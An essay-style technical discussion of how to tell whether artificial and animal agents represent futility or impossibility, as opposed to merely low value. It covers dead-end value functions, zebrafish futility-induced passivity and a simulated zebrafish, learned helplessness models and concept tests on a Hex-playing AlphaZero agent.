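If a shock stops within ten seconds 30 per cent of the time whether or not the animal presses a lever, pressing the lever is futile.

For an agent that makes many choices in a row, this condition is too weak. If a lever appears in a room only on the second step, nothing the agent does on the first step matters, yet trying isn't futile. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (Fatemi and Gowda, 2024) defines the "grit" of a future event, $\Gamma(s)$, as the lowest probability that it happens under any policy, and its "reachability", $\Lambda(s)$, as the highest. If the two are equal, every policy gives the event the same probability, and trying is futile.

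Both probabilities are 0 for a sealed goal, 1 for victory in a game the agent has already won, and one half for heads on a coin already in the air. Impossibility is therefore the special case of futility where both are 0. Futility has little to do with value. In the won game, further moves are equally futile whether the reward for winning arrives at the end of the game or has already arrived, but the value of the position is high in the first case and the value of playing on is 0 in the second.

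Experimenters separate futility from bad outcomes by matching the outcomes. *Basomedial amygdala activity in mice reflects specific and general aversion uncontrollability* describes a design in which one group of animals can escape a shock, and the time they take to escape sets the length of the inescapable shock for the other group. Both groups receive the same amount of shock and differ only in control. A tester could do the same with two trained agents by letting one affect its rewards and replaying those rewards to the other. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* points out that an environment nobody controls may be pleasant for a while, so matching good outcomes would be just as informative.

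Another way to measure control is to test whether knowing the action improves a prediction of the next state, as in *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*. A tester has to apply this to the right outcome, because an agent pacing around a sealed room controls its own position perfectly but has no influence over whether it gets the prize outside.

Lack of control can also look like lack of skill. *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* reports that people sometimes make deliberate mistakes to find out whether their performance affects the feedback. If failing on purpose hardly changes the feedback, they probably have little control. They should estimate their control in proportion to the difference in feedback divided by how well they normally perform. A poor player who sees a small difference may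 therefore have as much control as a good player who sees a large one. An agent that made such deliberate mistakes without being rewarded for them would give unusually direct evidence that it distinguishes lack of control from lack of skill.

### Three rooms with the same value

Suppose we put an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 in each of three rooms. An object $n$ steps away takes $n$ moves to reach and one more action to collect, so its reward is discounted to $0.9^n$ of its full amount. The run ends when the agent collects something or fails to open a door.

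- Room A has a goal worth 1 that is sealed off completely, and a prize of 0.11 one step away.
- Room B has a goal worth 1 that is 22 steps away.
- Room C has a goal worth 1 that is one step away, behind a door that opens with probability 0.11.

| Room | Value | Value if the goal is worth 10 | Value without discounting | $P^{*}$ for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.9\times0.11=0.099$ | 0.099 | 0.11 | 0 |
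| B | $0.9^{22}\approx0.098$ | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| C | $0.9\times0.11\times1=0.099$ | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A, B and C have almost identical values, although the goal is impossible in A, certain in B and unlikely in C. Multiplying the goal's reward by ten raises the values of B and C about tenfold and leaves A's value unchanged. Removing the discount makes the values of B and C differ.

The reason is simple. For a fixed policy, the value is

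$$V^{\pi}(s)=R\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^{k}\,P(\text{the agent collects the goal on step } k+1)+\text{value of everything else}$$

where $R$ is the goal's reward. Changing $R$ shows how large the sum is. In room A every term of it is 0.

This can mislead a tester when the room also contains something else worth having. If A's prize is in a room with an open route to a goal 100 steps away, the goal is worth $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, so the agent goes for the prize. Multiplying the goal's reward by ten doesn't change the agent's choice, and the value stays at 0.099, as in A. The goal's reward would have to be about 3,700 before the agent went for it. Removing the prize helps in theory, but the values to be compared are then 0 and 0.00003, and few neural networks are that precise.

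The figures in the table are also *correct* values. A trained critic with frozen weights can respond to the new reward only if it is visible, for instance as a number painted on the goal. The critic's estimate for room A might then rise as well, because larger numbers usually meant larger returns in training.

Value can even rank a hopeless state above one with some hope. Kolobov and colleagues work with costs in place of rewards. Suppose that a dead end costs $D$, and that some other state offers only one action, which costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and to the dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is

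$$\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D=D+\varepsilon$$

With $D=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the state with a 1 per cent chance of success has an expected cost of 100.01, and the dead end has a cost of 100. Raising $D$ doesn't help, because the difference is always $\varepsilon$. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent give up at a cost of $D$ wherever continuing would cost at least $D$. The agent then gives up in both states, so giving up doesn't show that it has distinguished them.

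Discounting can also favour a policy that is less likely to succeed. In an example from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023), the task is to keep returning to a good state forever. One action earns an average reward of 1/2 per step. The other earns 1 per step with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise leaves the agent stuck for good. With $\alpha=0.9$ and a discount factor close to 1, the agent chooses the second action, although that adds a 10 per cent chance of failing. The paper avoids this by not discounting the time between visits to the good state.

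### A value function that detects dead ends

The best objection to contrasting value with a representation of impossibility is that a value function can represent impossibility. Fatemi and Gowda prove that reachability is the optimal value function for an agent that gets a reward of 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Grit is the negative of the optimal value function for the same agent with a reward of −1 instead of 1. So the definitions above define values, though not the values that most agents learn.

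Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues introduced this construction in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to make exploration less wasteful. They call a final state undesired if it rules out the maximum return, and they call a state a dead end if every course of action from it eventually leads to an undesired final state. The agent gets a signal when the run ends badly but not when it enters the dead end, which may happen much earlier. When dead ends are common and rewards are far away, random exploration can take prohibitively long. To address this, they learn a second value function alongside the ordinary one and use it to limit how often the agent may try each action.

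In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to intensive care, where a dead end is a condition in which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. The second value function uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, including recovery, with no discounting. They prove that a state's optimal value is exactly −1 if and only if the state is a dead end.

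In a dead end, every run totals −1, so the average is −1. Conversely, no run can total less than −1, so the average can only be −1 if every run ends in death. Since the optimal value is that of the best policy, a value of −1 means that no policy does better.

For a single treatment $a$, they show that

$$-Q_D^{*}(s,a)=P_D+F_D+M_D$$

Here $P_D$ is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, and $F_D$ the probability that it leads to immediate death. $M_D$ is the probability that it leads to neither but the patient later dies despite the best possible care. Suppose a treatment has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a dead end and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient at once. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases, a quarter of the patients still die despite the best care. Then $-Q_D^{*}=0.5+0.1+0.4\times0.25=0.7$, which is the lowest achievable risk of death after this treatment.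 The rule $\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D^{*}(s,a)$ limits how often a policy should choose each action, so it should choose this treatment at most 30 per cent of the time.

Without discounting, a slow dead end has the same value as a quick one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain death after 22 steps would be worth about −0.098, about the same as an 11 per cent risk of death after one step, and the detector would fail to distinguish them, as it does with rooms B and C. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* keeps the discount and assumes that a run ends within $H$ steps of entering a dead end. The discounted cost of a dead end is then at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, which can be used as a threshold. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=5$, the threshold is about 0.66. But when outcomes are random, a state with a 70 per cent risk of immediate failure would also exceed it.

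Removing the discount can leave some values undetermined. If two squares connect only to each other, their undiscounted values must be equal, and any number satisfies that condition. With a discount of 0.9, each value must be 0.9 times the other, so both must be 0. The same problem arises without discounting in a sealed room where the agent can move around forever, and an estimate that starts at 0.6 there may stay at 0.6. Kolobov and colleagues add a step to their algorithm that finds and removes these traps. Fontanari and colleagues assume that every run eventually reaches either the target or a failure.

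It also matters that the detector learns about both kinds of ending. Fontanari and colleagues trained a version on failures alone, for a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward without falling. It classed every state as unsafe, which was consistent with its training data, but nearly a quarter of the states they tested were safe.

Learned detectors are less exact than the theorem. On a small navigation task with dead ends, Fatemi and colleagues found that a threshold of −0.7 separated most of the dead ends from the other states before training had fully converged. On the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, they raised a red flag when the median value across the 25 possible treatments fell below −0.25. Read literally, that value means a 25 per cent risk of death, which is far from certain. The method identified 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as being in dead ends up to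 48 hours before death, and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of survivors. Whether those deaths were really unavoidable remains unknown, because nobody can test every other sequence of treatments on the same patients. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

Simulation doesn't remove this difficulty either. Fontanari and colleagues ran 4,000 trials from each state to check their estimates, and they note that no finite number of trials can certify a success probability of exactly 1. The same is true of 0. After 4,000 failures, a success rate as high as about 1 in 1,300 is compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence, and this bound applies only to the policy that ran the trials. A tester who wants truly impossible cases should build them, using walls with no door, and confirm them with the backwards search.

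An agent can learn a quantity as a value function without its behaviour being merely value-like. The contrast between value and concept depends on whether the agent has such a quantity in addition to its estimate of the reward it trains for. An ordinary agent has a discounted critic that adds all its rewards together, which doesn't require a separate estimate of reachability. If an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a single goal, and it trains without discounting, then its optimal value equals $P^{*}$ and no test on that task can tell them apart.

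A dead-end detector may still not amount to a concept, because it covers only one fixed outcome. A network that has learned which states make the prize unreachable can't estimate whether the exit is reachable. The detector would meet the standard of recombination with a causal role if it took the goal as an input and gave correct answers for pairs of goals and obstacles absent from training, and if those answers changed what the agent did.

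### Five explanations for stopping

Sokoban is a convenient puzzle for comparing explanations. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. Shoham and Elidan (2021), in *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a box pushed into a corner. Suppose an agent stops playing when a board has become unsolvable.

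An agent that stops pushing boxes may, like the agent at the locked door, have a low value estimate, or it may be responding to a local cue, such as any box in a corner. Stopping on that cue is wrong when the corner is a marked square, and the cue misses other dead ends, such as two boxes side by side against a wall on unmarked squares, where neither can ever move again. The agent may be counting recent failures and stop after, say, 20 pushes without progress (larval zebrafish seem to have a similar counter). It may have an internal feature that registers whether the board is solvable but affects only the decision to stop. Finally, it may have a concept that it also uses elsewhere, for example to decide which of two boards to attempt or whether to use a limited supply of "undo" moves.

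The table gives what each explanation predicts if the agent's weights are frozen and it can see whatever the tester has changed.

| Explanation | New layouts | Changed rewards | Restored possibility | Use in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value estimate | Stops where the board resembles ones that paid little | Often resumes when the goal pays more, unless the critic has learned that such goals never pay | Resumes if similar open boards paid well in training | Little, unless the new task rewards similar things |
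| Local cue or habit | Stops wherever the cue appears, and misses dead ends without it | No change | Keeps stopping while the cue remains | Repeats the old response to the cue, whether or not it helps |
| Counter of recent failures | Tries at first, however hopeless the board, then stops after the usual number of failures | No change | Resumes only when the count falls or resets | Gives up after a similar number of failures |
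| Solvability feature used for one decision | Stops at unfamiliar dead ends too | Still stops if the goal is unreachable | Resumes once it sees that the board is solvable | Stops correctly but can't use the feature for any other decision |
| Concept used across tasks | Stops at unfamiliar dead ends too | Still stops if the goal is unreachable | Resumes once it sees that the board is solvable | Uses the same representation for new decisions, with little or no further training |

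Value networks also generalise, so a sufficiently accurate critic would match the last two rows in the first three columns. The last column is harder to match, because an estimate of the old rewards is a poor guide to a task with different rewards. Only that column separates a solvability feature from a concept. Statistical tests on the agent's activations can help when behaviour doesn't distinguish a critic from a solvability feature.

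Tests that restore possibility need careful interpretation, because an agent's general representation of control may itself keep it from trying again. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes the classic finding that animals exposed to unavoidable shocks later failed to escape in a different environment where escape was possible. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* models this with two variables, one for control in a particular context and one for control in general. Its simulated agents first see a red cue, after which a shock follows 90 per cent of the time whatever they do. They then see a black cue, after which pulling a chain prevents the shock 90 per cent of the time and any other action prevents it only 10 per cent of the time. One agent spends 500 trials in the first context and the other spends 7,000, because helplessness in animals appears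 only after long experience. This difference was expected to affect the general variable.

An agent with a general estimate of its own control might sit still beside an open door because it wrongly generalised from many closed ones. An agent with only a habit tied to the door's appearance would behave the same way. The tester can tell the two apart by letting the agent succeed a few times with some unrelated obstacle. Those successes should raise a general estimate of control and get the agent moving at the door, but they should not change the habit.

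## Giving up after failure in fish and simulated fish

An agent that only counts its recent failures can look as if it recognises futility. The best-understood counter of this kind is in the brain of the larval zebrafish. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) held young fish in place in a virtual-reality arena where a striped pattern drifted past, as if a current were carrying them off. Normally the pattern responded when the fish tried to swim, so they seemed to make headway. The researchers then cut that link, so that swimming no longer changed anything the fish could see. The fish kept trying for a while, with stronger but less frequent swims and larger turns, and then stopped, which the researchers call futility-induced passivity. After a pause they tried again, and the cycle repeated.

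Because larval zebrafish are transparent, a microscope could record most of the cells in their brains during these cycles. A cluster of neurons at the base of the brain releases noradrenaline when the fish swims but the expected motion doesn't appear. Radial astrocytes, a type of glial (non-neuronal) cell, respond with a rise in calcium, which builds up over successive failures. The astrocytes then activate inhibitory neurons, which suppress swimming.

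Mu and colleagues also gave fish runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 failed swims. The noradrenergic neurons responded from the first failure. Calcium in the astrocytes began to rise after about two failures and kept rising even after the neurons' response had levelled off. In another experiment, each swim moved the scene only with a certain probability, and the calcium level, averaged over 14 fish, reflected that probability. The astrocytes therefore hold something like a running estimate of how often swimming fails.

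### Fatigue and causation

Fatigue could also make a fish stop swimming. To rule this out, Mu and colleagues either made the scene drift faster while the link was cut, or left the link intact and reduced how far each swim moved the scene. Both changes made the fish more passive, even though each swim was no stronger and they made fewer swims before stopping. If fatigue were the cause, less exertion should have made them less passive. The neurons that move the eyes also stayed active during the pauses, so the fish had not shut down altogether.

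The researchers then manipulated the circuit directly.

| Manipulation | Effect | Fish | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the noradrenergic cluster | Much less passivity | 5 | 0.007 |
| Destroying the locus coeruleus, another source of noradrenaline | No clear change | 10 | 0.95 |
| Destroying the dorsal raphe nucleus, a source of serotonin | No clear change | 6 | 0.40 |
| Stimulating the noradrenergic cluster with light | Less swimming | 6 | 0.002 |
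| The same stimulation after destroying glia | No clear change | 6 | 0.27 |
| Stimulating astrocytes with a drug | More passivity | 7 | 0.003 |
| Stimulating astrocytes with light | Less swimming | 9 | 0.0001 |

Silencing the astrocytes reduced passivity. The drug made fish stop even when their swimming still moved the scene, so the astrocyte signal alone is enough to stop them. Control fish that lacked the drug or light receptors showed no comparable effect. The groups are small, but the results are consistent with each other.

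### Mismatch is broader than futility

Once swimming no longer moved the scene, it was equally futile at every drift speed, yet the fish became more passive when the drift was faster. They also became more passive when each swim moved the scene only slightly, even though swimming was not futile then.

In the most telling condition, swimming moved the scene the wrong way, so the fish could control what it saw but gained nothing from it. The noradrenergic neurons responded more strongly here than when swimming had no effect. They evidently signal a mismatch between what the fish expects to see when it swims and what it actually sees, and futility is only one possible cause of that mismatch. The distinction hardly matters in a river, where nothing reverses the view when a fish swims, but a tester can build environments in which mismatch and futility occur separately.

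### A simulated fish with its own reward

In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) looked for a goal that would produce the same cycle in an artificial agent. They built a simulated swimmer with five motorised joints and low-resolution vision and trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, the swimmer moves freely over a drifting pattern and earns a reward for reaching a spot ahead of it, where it can then rest. Meanwhile, a neural network called a world model learns to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. The researchers then freeze this model, now called the fixed prior, so that it keeps predicting what swimming would normally do.

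In the second stage the swimmer's head is fixed and its movements have no effect on the scene. A new policy and a second world model start learning from scratch. The mismatch $\epsilon_t$ is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, and the agent's reward depends on how far the mismatch is from its own recent average:

$$\hat\epsilon_t=0.99\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}+0.01\,\epsilon_t,\qquad r_t=|\hat\epsilon_t-\epsilon_t|$$

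A penalty for effort is subtracted from this. Keller and colleagues call the method 3M-Progress, for Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress. (They print the two weights the other way round, which would leave the average with almost no memory. Their description of a slow accumulator fits the version above.)

To see why this produces cycles, suppose the mismatch is 1 whenever the agent swims, because the prior predicts motion and the newer model doesn't, and 0 whenever it rests. If we ignore the effort penalty and start the average at 0, the first step of swimming gives a reward of 0.99. After 100 steps the average has risen to 0.63, so another step of swimming would give 0.36 and stopping would give 0.63. After 100 steps of rest the average has fallen to 0.23, and swimming is again the better choice. An agent that always swims or always rests ends up with almost no reward.

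By the same arithmetic, how often the agent switches makes little difference to its reward. It would earn about 0.46 per step by alternating in blocks of 100 steps, and about 0.50 by switching at every step. The reward therefore explains the alternation better than it explains the length of each bout.

Within 10 million steps of training, the agents learned to alternate between swimming and resting. Agents trained with four other drives, which reward things like prediction error or disagreement among several world models, settled into constant activity or constant rest. The second stage used no external reward, though the prior came from a stage that did.

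### How good the match was

For each recorded neuron or astrocyte, Keller and colleagues found the unit in the agent's network whose activity correlated best with it around switches between swimming and rest. By this measure, activity in one real fish predicts activity in another almost perfectly. The 3M-Progress agent captured nearly all the variance that any model could be expected to explain. It also did better than a hand-written controller that implements the circuit Mu and colleagues proposed.

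This is less impressive than it sounds, because the target is simple. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, an account of a talk by Keller, Hadi (2026) notes that two underlying patterns account for nearly all the variation in the fish's brain activity during this behaviour. In the agent, one of the corresponding patterns is high during swimming and the other ramps up before a stop. With so few patterns to match and many units to choose from, a model can score well for the wrong reasons. One agent, rewarded for prediction error, matched about 60 per cent of the neural variance without producing the cycle. Keller concluded that a model must match both behaviour and brain activity. That is a sensible requirement, but meeting it doesn't establish what the activity represents.

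The group's later work is also a reason for caution about how far this drive generalises. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) compared 20 drives in a simulated fruit fly. The best match was a drive that rewards an agent for learning a varied set of distinguishable skills. They describe the zebrafish work as limited to two coarse states, activity and passivity.

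### Does the agent realise anything?

Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI*, a news article, quotes Aran Nayebi, who co-supervised the project. He says that the model "realizes it's futile and then it suppresses its actions" before starting up again. The article adds that the simulated fish did this without any prior training. The abstract of the published zebrafish paper, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, makes the narrower claim that the agent used no behavioural or neural data from fish. It had in fact practised for millions of steps in the very situation in which the researchers tested it, with a reward that made alternating profitable. (The article also has biologists severing the fish's ability to use its tail, when what they cut was the link between swimming and the scene.)

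3M-Progress rewards the agent for swimming that doesn't work, as long as the mismatch between what happens and what the prior predicts is still new. The agent stops when the mismatch has become familiar, and it starts again when rest has made the mismatch worth seeking out. If the water behaved as the prior predicts, the mismatch would stay near zero and swimming would bring only the effort penalty. "Realizes it's futile" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the agent stops because swimming doesn't work.

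The two world models also serve only to generate the reward. The policy doesn't use them to plan, so deleting them after training wouldn't change the behaviour. Any representation of futility would have to be in the policy or the critic. Keller and colleagues expect units there that resemble the fish's noradrenergic neurons and astrocytes, arguing that the critic needs such units to estimate value. If they are right, the futility-like activity is part of a value estimate, as a sceptic would have guessed.

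These findings don't prove that the agent lacks a separate representation of futility. Keller and colleagues compared activity, but they did not disable the matching units to see whether the agent would then keep swimming. They also tested the agents in the disconnected environment the agents had trained in, when reconnecting the scene would have been informative.

### The case for a minimal concept

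The case for concept possession is stronger for the living fish than for the simulated one. The living fish's noradrenergic neurons respond little when the scene drifts and the fish isn't swimming, so they are responding to the relation between an action and its effect, not just to the drifting scene. Its astrocytes combine evidence about that relation over time, and the result controls what the fish does. The passivity also occurs outside virtual reality. When Mu and colleagues put a fish in slowly setting agarose, a gel that hindered its tail, the fish gave up in a similar way and its astrocytes showed a similar rise in calcium.

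The signal can also be wrong, for example when a drug activates the astrocytes of a fish that is swimming successfully. Many philosophers think that an internal state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Someone with an undemanding view of concepts could reasonably say that the fish has a concept close to "my swimming isn't working".

That content is much narrower than futility. Someone who has the concept of futility can apply it to pushing a door or pleading with an official, but the evidence from this circuit concerns swimming. The fish's continued eye movements are consistent with both explanations. Nothing had blocked them, so the fish was right not to give up on them, but they would also have continued if the signal were wired only to swimming. Larval zebrafish can associate particular actions with outcomes, and *A zebrafish circuit for behavioral credit assignment*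 (Malik, 2025) describes a different pathway that supports this. It would be useful to know whether that pathway uses the astrocytes' signal, because a concept should be available to more than one kind of decision.

An animal doesn't need language to report something. For example, a researcher could try to train a fish to turn left after its swimming has been ineffective and right after it has been effective. Success would show that information about whether swimming worked can drive a response other than stopping, though the fish might be relying on some other trace of what had happened.

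The test of whether an agent revises its behaviour when told something can also be adapted for animals. In the arena, the fish can discover that swimming works again only by swimming. Passive fish also respond less to moving patterns, which probably makes the change harder to notice. Suppose that a blue light came on whenever swimming began to work again, and that the fish had learned what the light meant. If the fish resumed swimming at the light while its calcium was still high, something other than the accumulator would have overridden it. Trying again after a pause doesn't show this. It also doesn't clearly meet Allen's standard of detecting one's own errors, because the fish tries again whether or not stopping was a mistake.

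The criterion requires both recombination and a causal role. There is unusually strong evidence that the fish's signal has a causal role, but little evidence of recombination. Neither has yet been shown in the simulated fish.

### Helplessness that spreads

Learned helplessness comes closer to recombination, because the animal carries the effects of failure into new situations. In Seligman and Maier's 1967 experiment, most dogs that had received inescapable shocks in a harness later failed to escape shocks in a different box by jumping a barrier. Dogs that could end the same shocks in the harness learned to jump. Both the place and the required action were new, so a habit tied to the harness can't explain the difference.

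In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed part of their explanation. They now argued that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that animals instead learn that they have control. Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, summarises the neuroscience behind this view: the dorsal raphe nucleus promotes passivity, and part of the prefrontal cortex inhibits this nucleus when the animal has control. If this view is right, any concept involved may be a concept of control. Destroying the same nucleus in zebrafish made no clear difference, which suggests that their passivity has another mechanism, although six fish are too few to be sure.

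In 2009, Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan formalised controllability as a feature of an agent's prior beliefs about the environments it is likely to meet. Experience in one environment changes the beliefs the agent brings to the next, so helplessness can result from sound reasoning about an unlucky history.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose that in controllable situations the right response stops a shock 90 per cent of the time, and that in uncontrollable ones the shock stops 30 per cent of the time whatever the animal does. An animal with no relevant history gives even odds to the two. After one failed attempt, it should put the probability that it has no control at

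$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.1}=0.875$$

Another animal has met nine situations, eight of them uncontrollable. By a standard estimate, the prior probability that the next will be uncontrollable is $9/11$, or about 0.82. The same failed attempt raises that probability to 0.97. The animal therefore has good reason to give up sooner, even in a place it has never seen and after trying an action only once.

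Lieder, Goodman and Huys asked in 2013 how complex a learner must be to show such transfer. Their simulated learner estimated how actions lead to outcomes at three levels of abstraction, from the particular situation up to situations in general. Without a separate belief about control, it reproduced both the failure to escape and the finding that inescapable shocks make animals slower to learn how to get food. Even transfer from shocks to food could therefore come from layered statistics about actions and outcomes. Such a learner would still have learned much more than how bad shocks are, because it would expect actions to make little difference even when the actions and outcomes were new. On a fairly undemanding reading of the recombination requirement, that expectation is a concept of control, even if the animal applies it where escape is possible.

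### An agent with a "helplessness" signal

Shahid aimed to build an agent that detects when it has fallen into learned helplessness and gets itself out. The agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid, where it receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.01 for an ordinary step. In the middle is a 5-by-5 trap where every action brings a penalty of 0.1, though a figure in the paper gives it as 2. The agent can walk out of the trap at any time, but ordinary agents that have received enough penalties there may learn such low values for every action that they stay stuck.

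The added component, called the Agency Circuit, includes a network that reads the last 50 steps and outputs a "helplessness" score between 0 and 1. The circuit adjusts this score using a "control" variable. When the adjusted score exceeds 0.8, the circuit makes the agent take a random move, but only inside a region the designer has marked as the trap, and only if it hasn't intervened very recently. Each forced move pushes the "control" variable towards 1, which lowers the adjusted score. This happens whether or not the move had any effect, so the variable doesn't measure control.

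Agents with the circuit usually reached the goal, while a standard agent and a curiosity-driven one almost never did. The circuit also worked without retraining in two new traps, one where 90 per cent of actions failed and one that sent the agent back to the start. Shahid concludes that the agent can identify a general state of helplessness whatever its cause. But both new traps deducted the same 0.1 per action, and the circuit still had the designer's map of where the trap was.

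The score comes from training the network to predict the penalties of the next 20 steps. With Shahid's discount factor of 0.99, 20 steps in the trap add up to a penalty of about 1.82. Twenty steps of pacing around a sealed room, at the ordinary penalty of 0.01 per step, would add up to about 0.18. Before scaling, the network's target is therefore ten times larger in a trap the agent can leave than in a room it can't. "Helplessness" is the kind of label McDermott complained about, because the score is a short-range estimate of value. A network trained to predict how much the next state depends on the agent's action would be closer to measuring helplessness.

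## Designing behavioural tests

A behavioural test is informative only if rival explanations predict different behaviour. In the Agency Circuit's two new traps, they predicted the same behaviour. Suppose an agent with the concept would pass a test 95 per cent of the time, and an agent with only a value estimate would pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the agent has the concept by 95/90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If the agent with only a value estimate would pass just 20 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75.

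### Forced moves in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that plays the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Pieces never move, and no game can end in a draw. The agent used AlphaZero, in which a neural network estimates the value of the position and gives each move a probability, and a search uses both to look ahead before the agent plays.

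The researchers chose nine patterns that Hex players recognise and treated each as a concept. In the simplest, the bridge, two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Three larger patterns (crescent, trapezoid and span) also guarantee a connection in the middle of the board, and another guarantees a connection to an edge. Two more involve ladders, which are runs of forced moves along an edge. The last two are dead cells and captured cells, which a player should leave alone.

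Testing the first seven on ordinary boards would have been unfair to the agent. It trained on a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, with no discount, so it had no reason to win quickly. It could recognise a bridge perfectly well and still ignore it because another route also won. The researchers therefore built boards where only the right reply would do:

1. Put the pattern at a random place on an empty board.
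2. Connect it to the agent's own edges, so that completing the pattern wins the game.
3. Give the opponent a chain that will win if the agent replies wrongly.
4. Add enough random pieces to make the position legal.

The opponent then attacks the pattern, and the agent either makes the expected moves and wins, or loses the game. Each concept had 100 such boards. Without the third step, the pass rate fell because the agent often took a longer route to victory.

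The tests covered 21 snapshots of the agent from different points in training. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win. Its performance improved about halfway through, and it improved earlier with search than when the network played alone. The network had begun to favour the correct moves earlier still, but not by enough to play them.

Lovering and colleagues also trained probes to detect each concept in the network's activations, using 2,500 boards per concept. They scored each probe by subtracting the accuracy that probes reached on scrambled boards. Scores were high for patterns that could win at once, which were clearest in the network's final layers, and slightly lower for patterns that mattered only later, which were clearest in its middle layers. Scores were low for the two ladder patterns, perhaps because these occur only along edges and are easy to detect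 on any board, scrambled or not. The agent's play began to improve before the probes did, which suggests that the patterns first emerged from the search and the network learned them by imitating it. Even information about which cells touch each other became detectable only after play had begun to improve.

With enough search, a program can find the right reply on every forced board by trying the alternatives, even if its network represents no pattern. A tester who asks whether "the agent" has a concept therefore needs to specify whether "the agent" includes the search.

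Lovering and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for having the concept. They concede that one rule, "interrupt the opponent's nearly finished chain", would fit every forced board, but reply that pass rates differed between concepts and that the agent would need the specific pattern to carry out the rule. The first reply is weak because one rule may be easier to apply to a bridge than to a trapezoid. Better boards wouldn't remove the problem either. In Hex, the only way to block every route the opponent has is to complete a chain of one's own, so a board where the next few moves decide the game can't separate blocking from connecting. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent failed on the same boards where the probes failed.

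### Dead cells

A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whichever player fills it. A captured cell is one that a player effectively owns, because that player can respond to any opposing move there by making the opponent's piece useless. A forced move can't test for either concept, since the correct behaviour is to play elsewhere. Lovering and colleagues instead let the agent play against itself from boards that contained such a cell, and counted the test as passed if the agent never filled the cell.

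This was the agent's worst result. At the end of training, it still made useless moves in 25 per cent of the tests. The probes also detected these two concepts less well than most of the others. This part of the study is the most relevant to futility, because filling a dead cell is a clear case of an action that makes no difference.

The result is hard to interpret, though, because a wasted move usually didn't reduce the agent's reward. A win was worth exactly 1 whether it came immediately or three moves later. In one endgame, most moves had a value above 0.98, and the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. The agent may have been unable to recognise dead cells, or it may have had no reason to avoid them. Passing the test is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have avoided a dead cell only when another move improved its chances.

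With these rewards, the value of a position depends only on the chance of winning, so a dead cell is a cell whose colour never changes the value. An agent with a perfect critic could find every dead cell by comparing positions, so no test within ordinary Hex can distinguish having the concept from having accurate values.

Changing the rules of Hex might help distinguish having the concept of a dead cell from a value-like tendency to avoid dead cells. In the reversed form of Hex, the player who completes a chain loses. A piece in a dead cell can't help to complete a chain, so filling one is never worse than any other move, though the same fact makes dead cells worth avoiding in ordinary Hex.

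A tester could train a network on both games, with an input that shows which one it is playing, and charge a small cost per move in the ordinary game so that waste matters. One of the known dead-cell patterns would never appear in the reversed game during training. If the network alone, without search, avoids that pattern in the ordinary game and heads for it in the reversed one, it is probably reusing a representation of "makes no difference". A trained aversion to the pattern would carry over unchanged. (A critic that had generalised from the other dead-cell patterns could also pass, so the result would need support from inside the network.)

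### One imagined outcome or several

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem with children who can't yet explain their choices. In *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, Leahy and Carey distinguish two ways of representing a possibility. With a *minimal* representation, a child imagines one outcome and treats it as fact. With a *modal* representation, the child marks an outcome as merely possible, and can therefore consider two incompatible outcomes for the same event.

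The forked tube task tests for the difference. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and a child who covers both exits always catches it. Children aged two and a half almost always cover only one exit and miss half the time. Great apes do the same, even after as many as 96 trials. Around their third birthday, children start to use both hands, but not from the first trial, and they often go back to using one. By their fourth birthday, most use both hands from the first trial.

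In the three-container task, an experimenter hides one prize in a container that stands alone and another in one of a pair, without letting the child see which. The child may open one container. Choosing the single container guarantees a prize, yet children aged two and a half to three choose it only about half the time, as do chimpanzees. *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) considers two possible explanations. The children may imagine the second prize in one member of the pair, believe it is there, and treat that container and the single one as equally good. Or they may choose at random between the single container and the pair.

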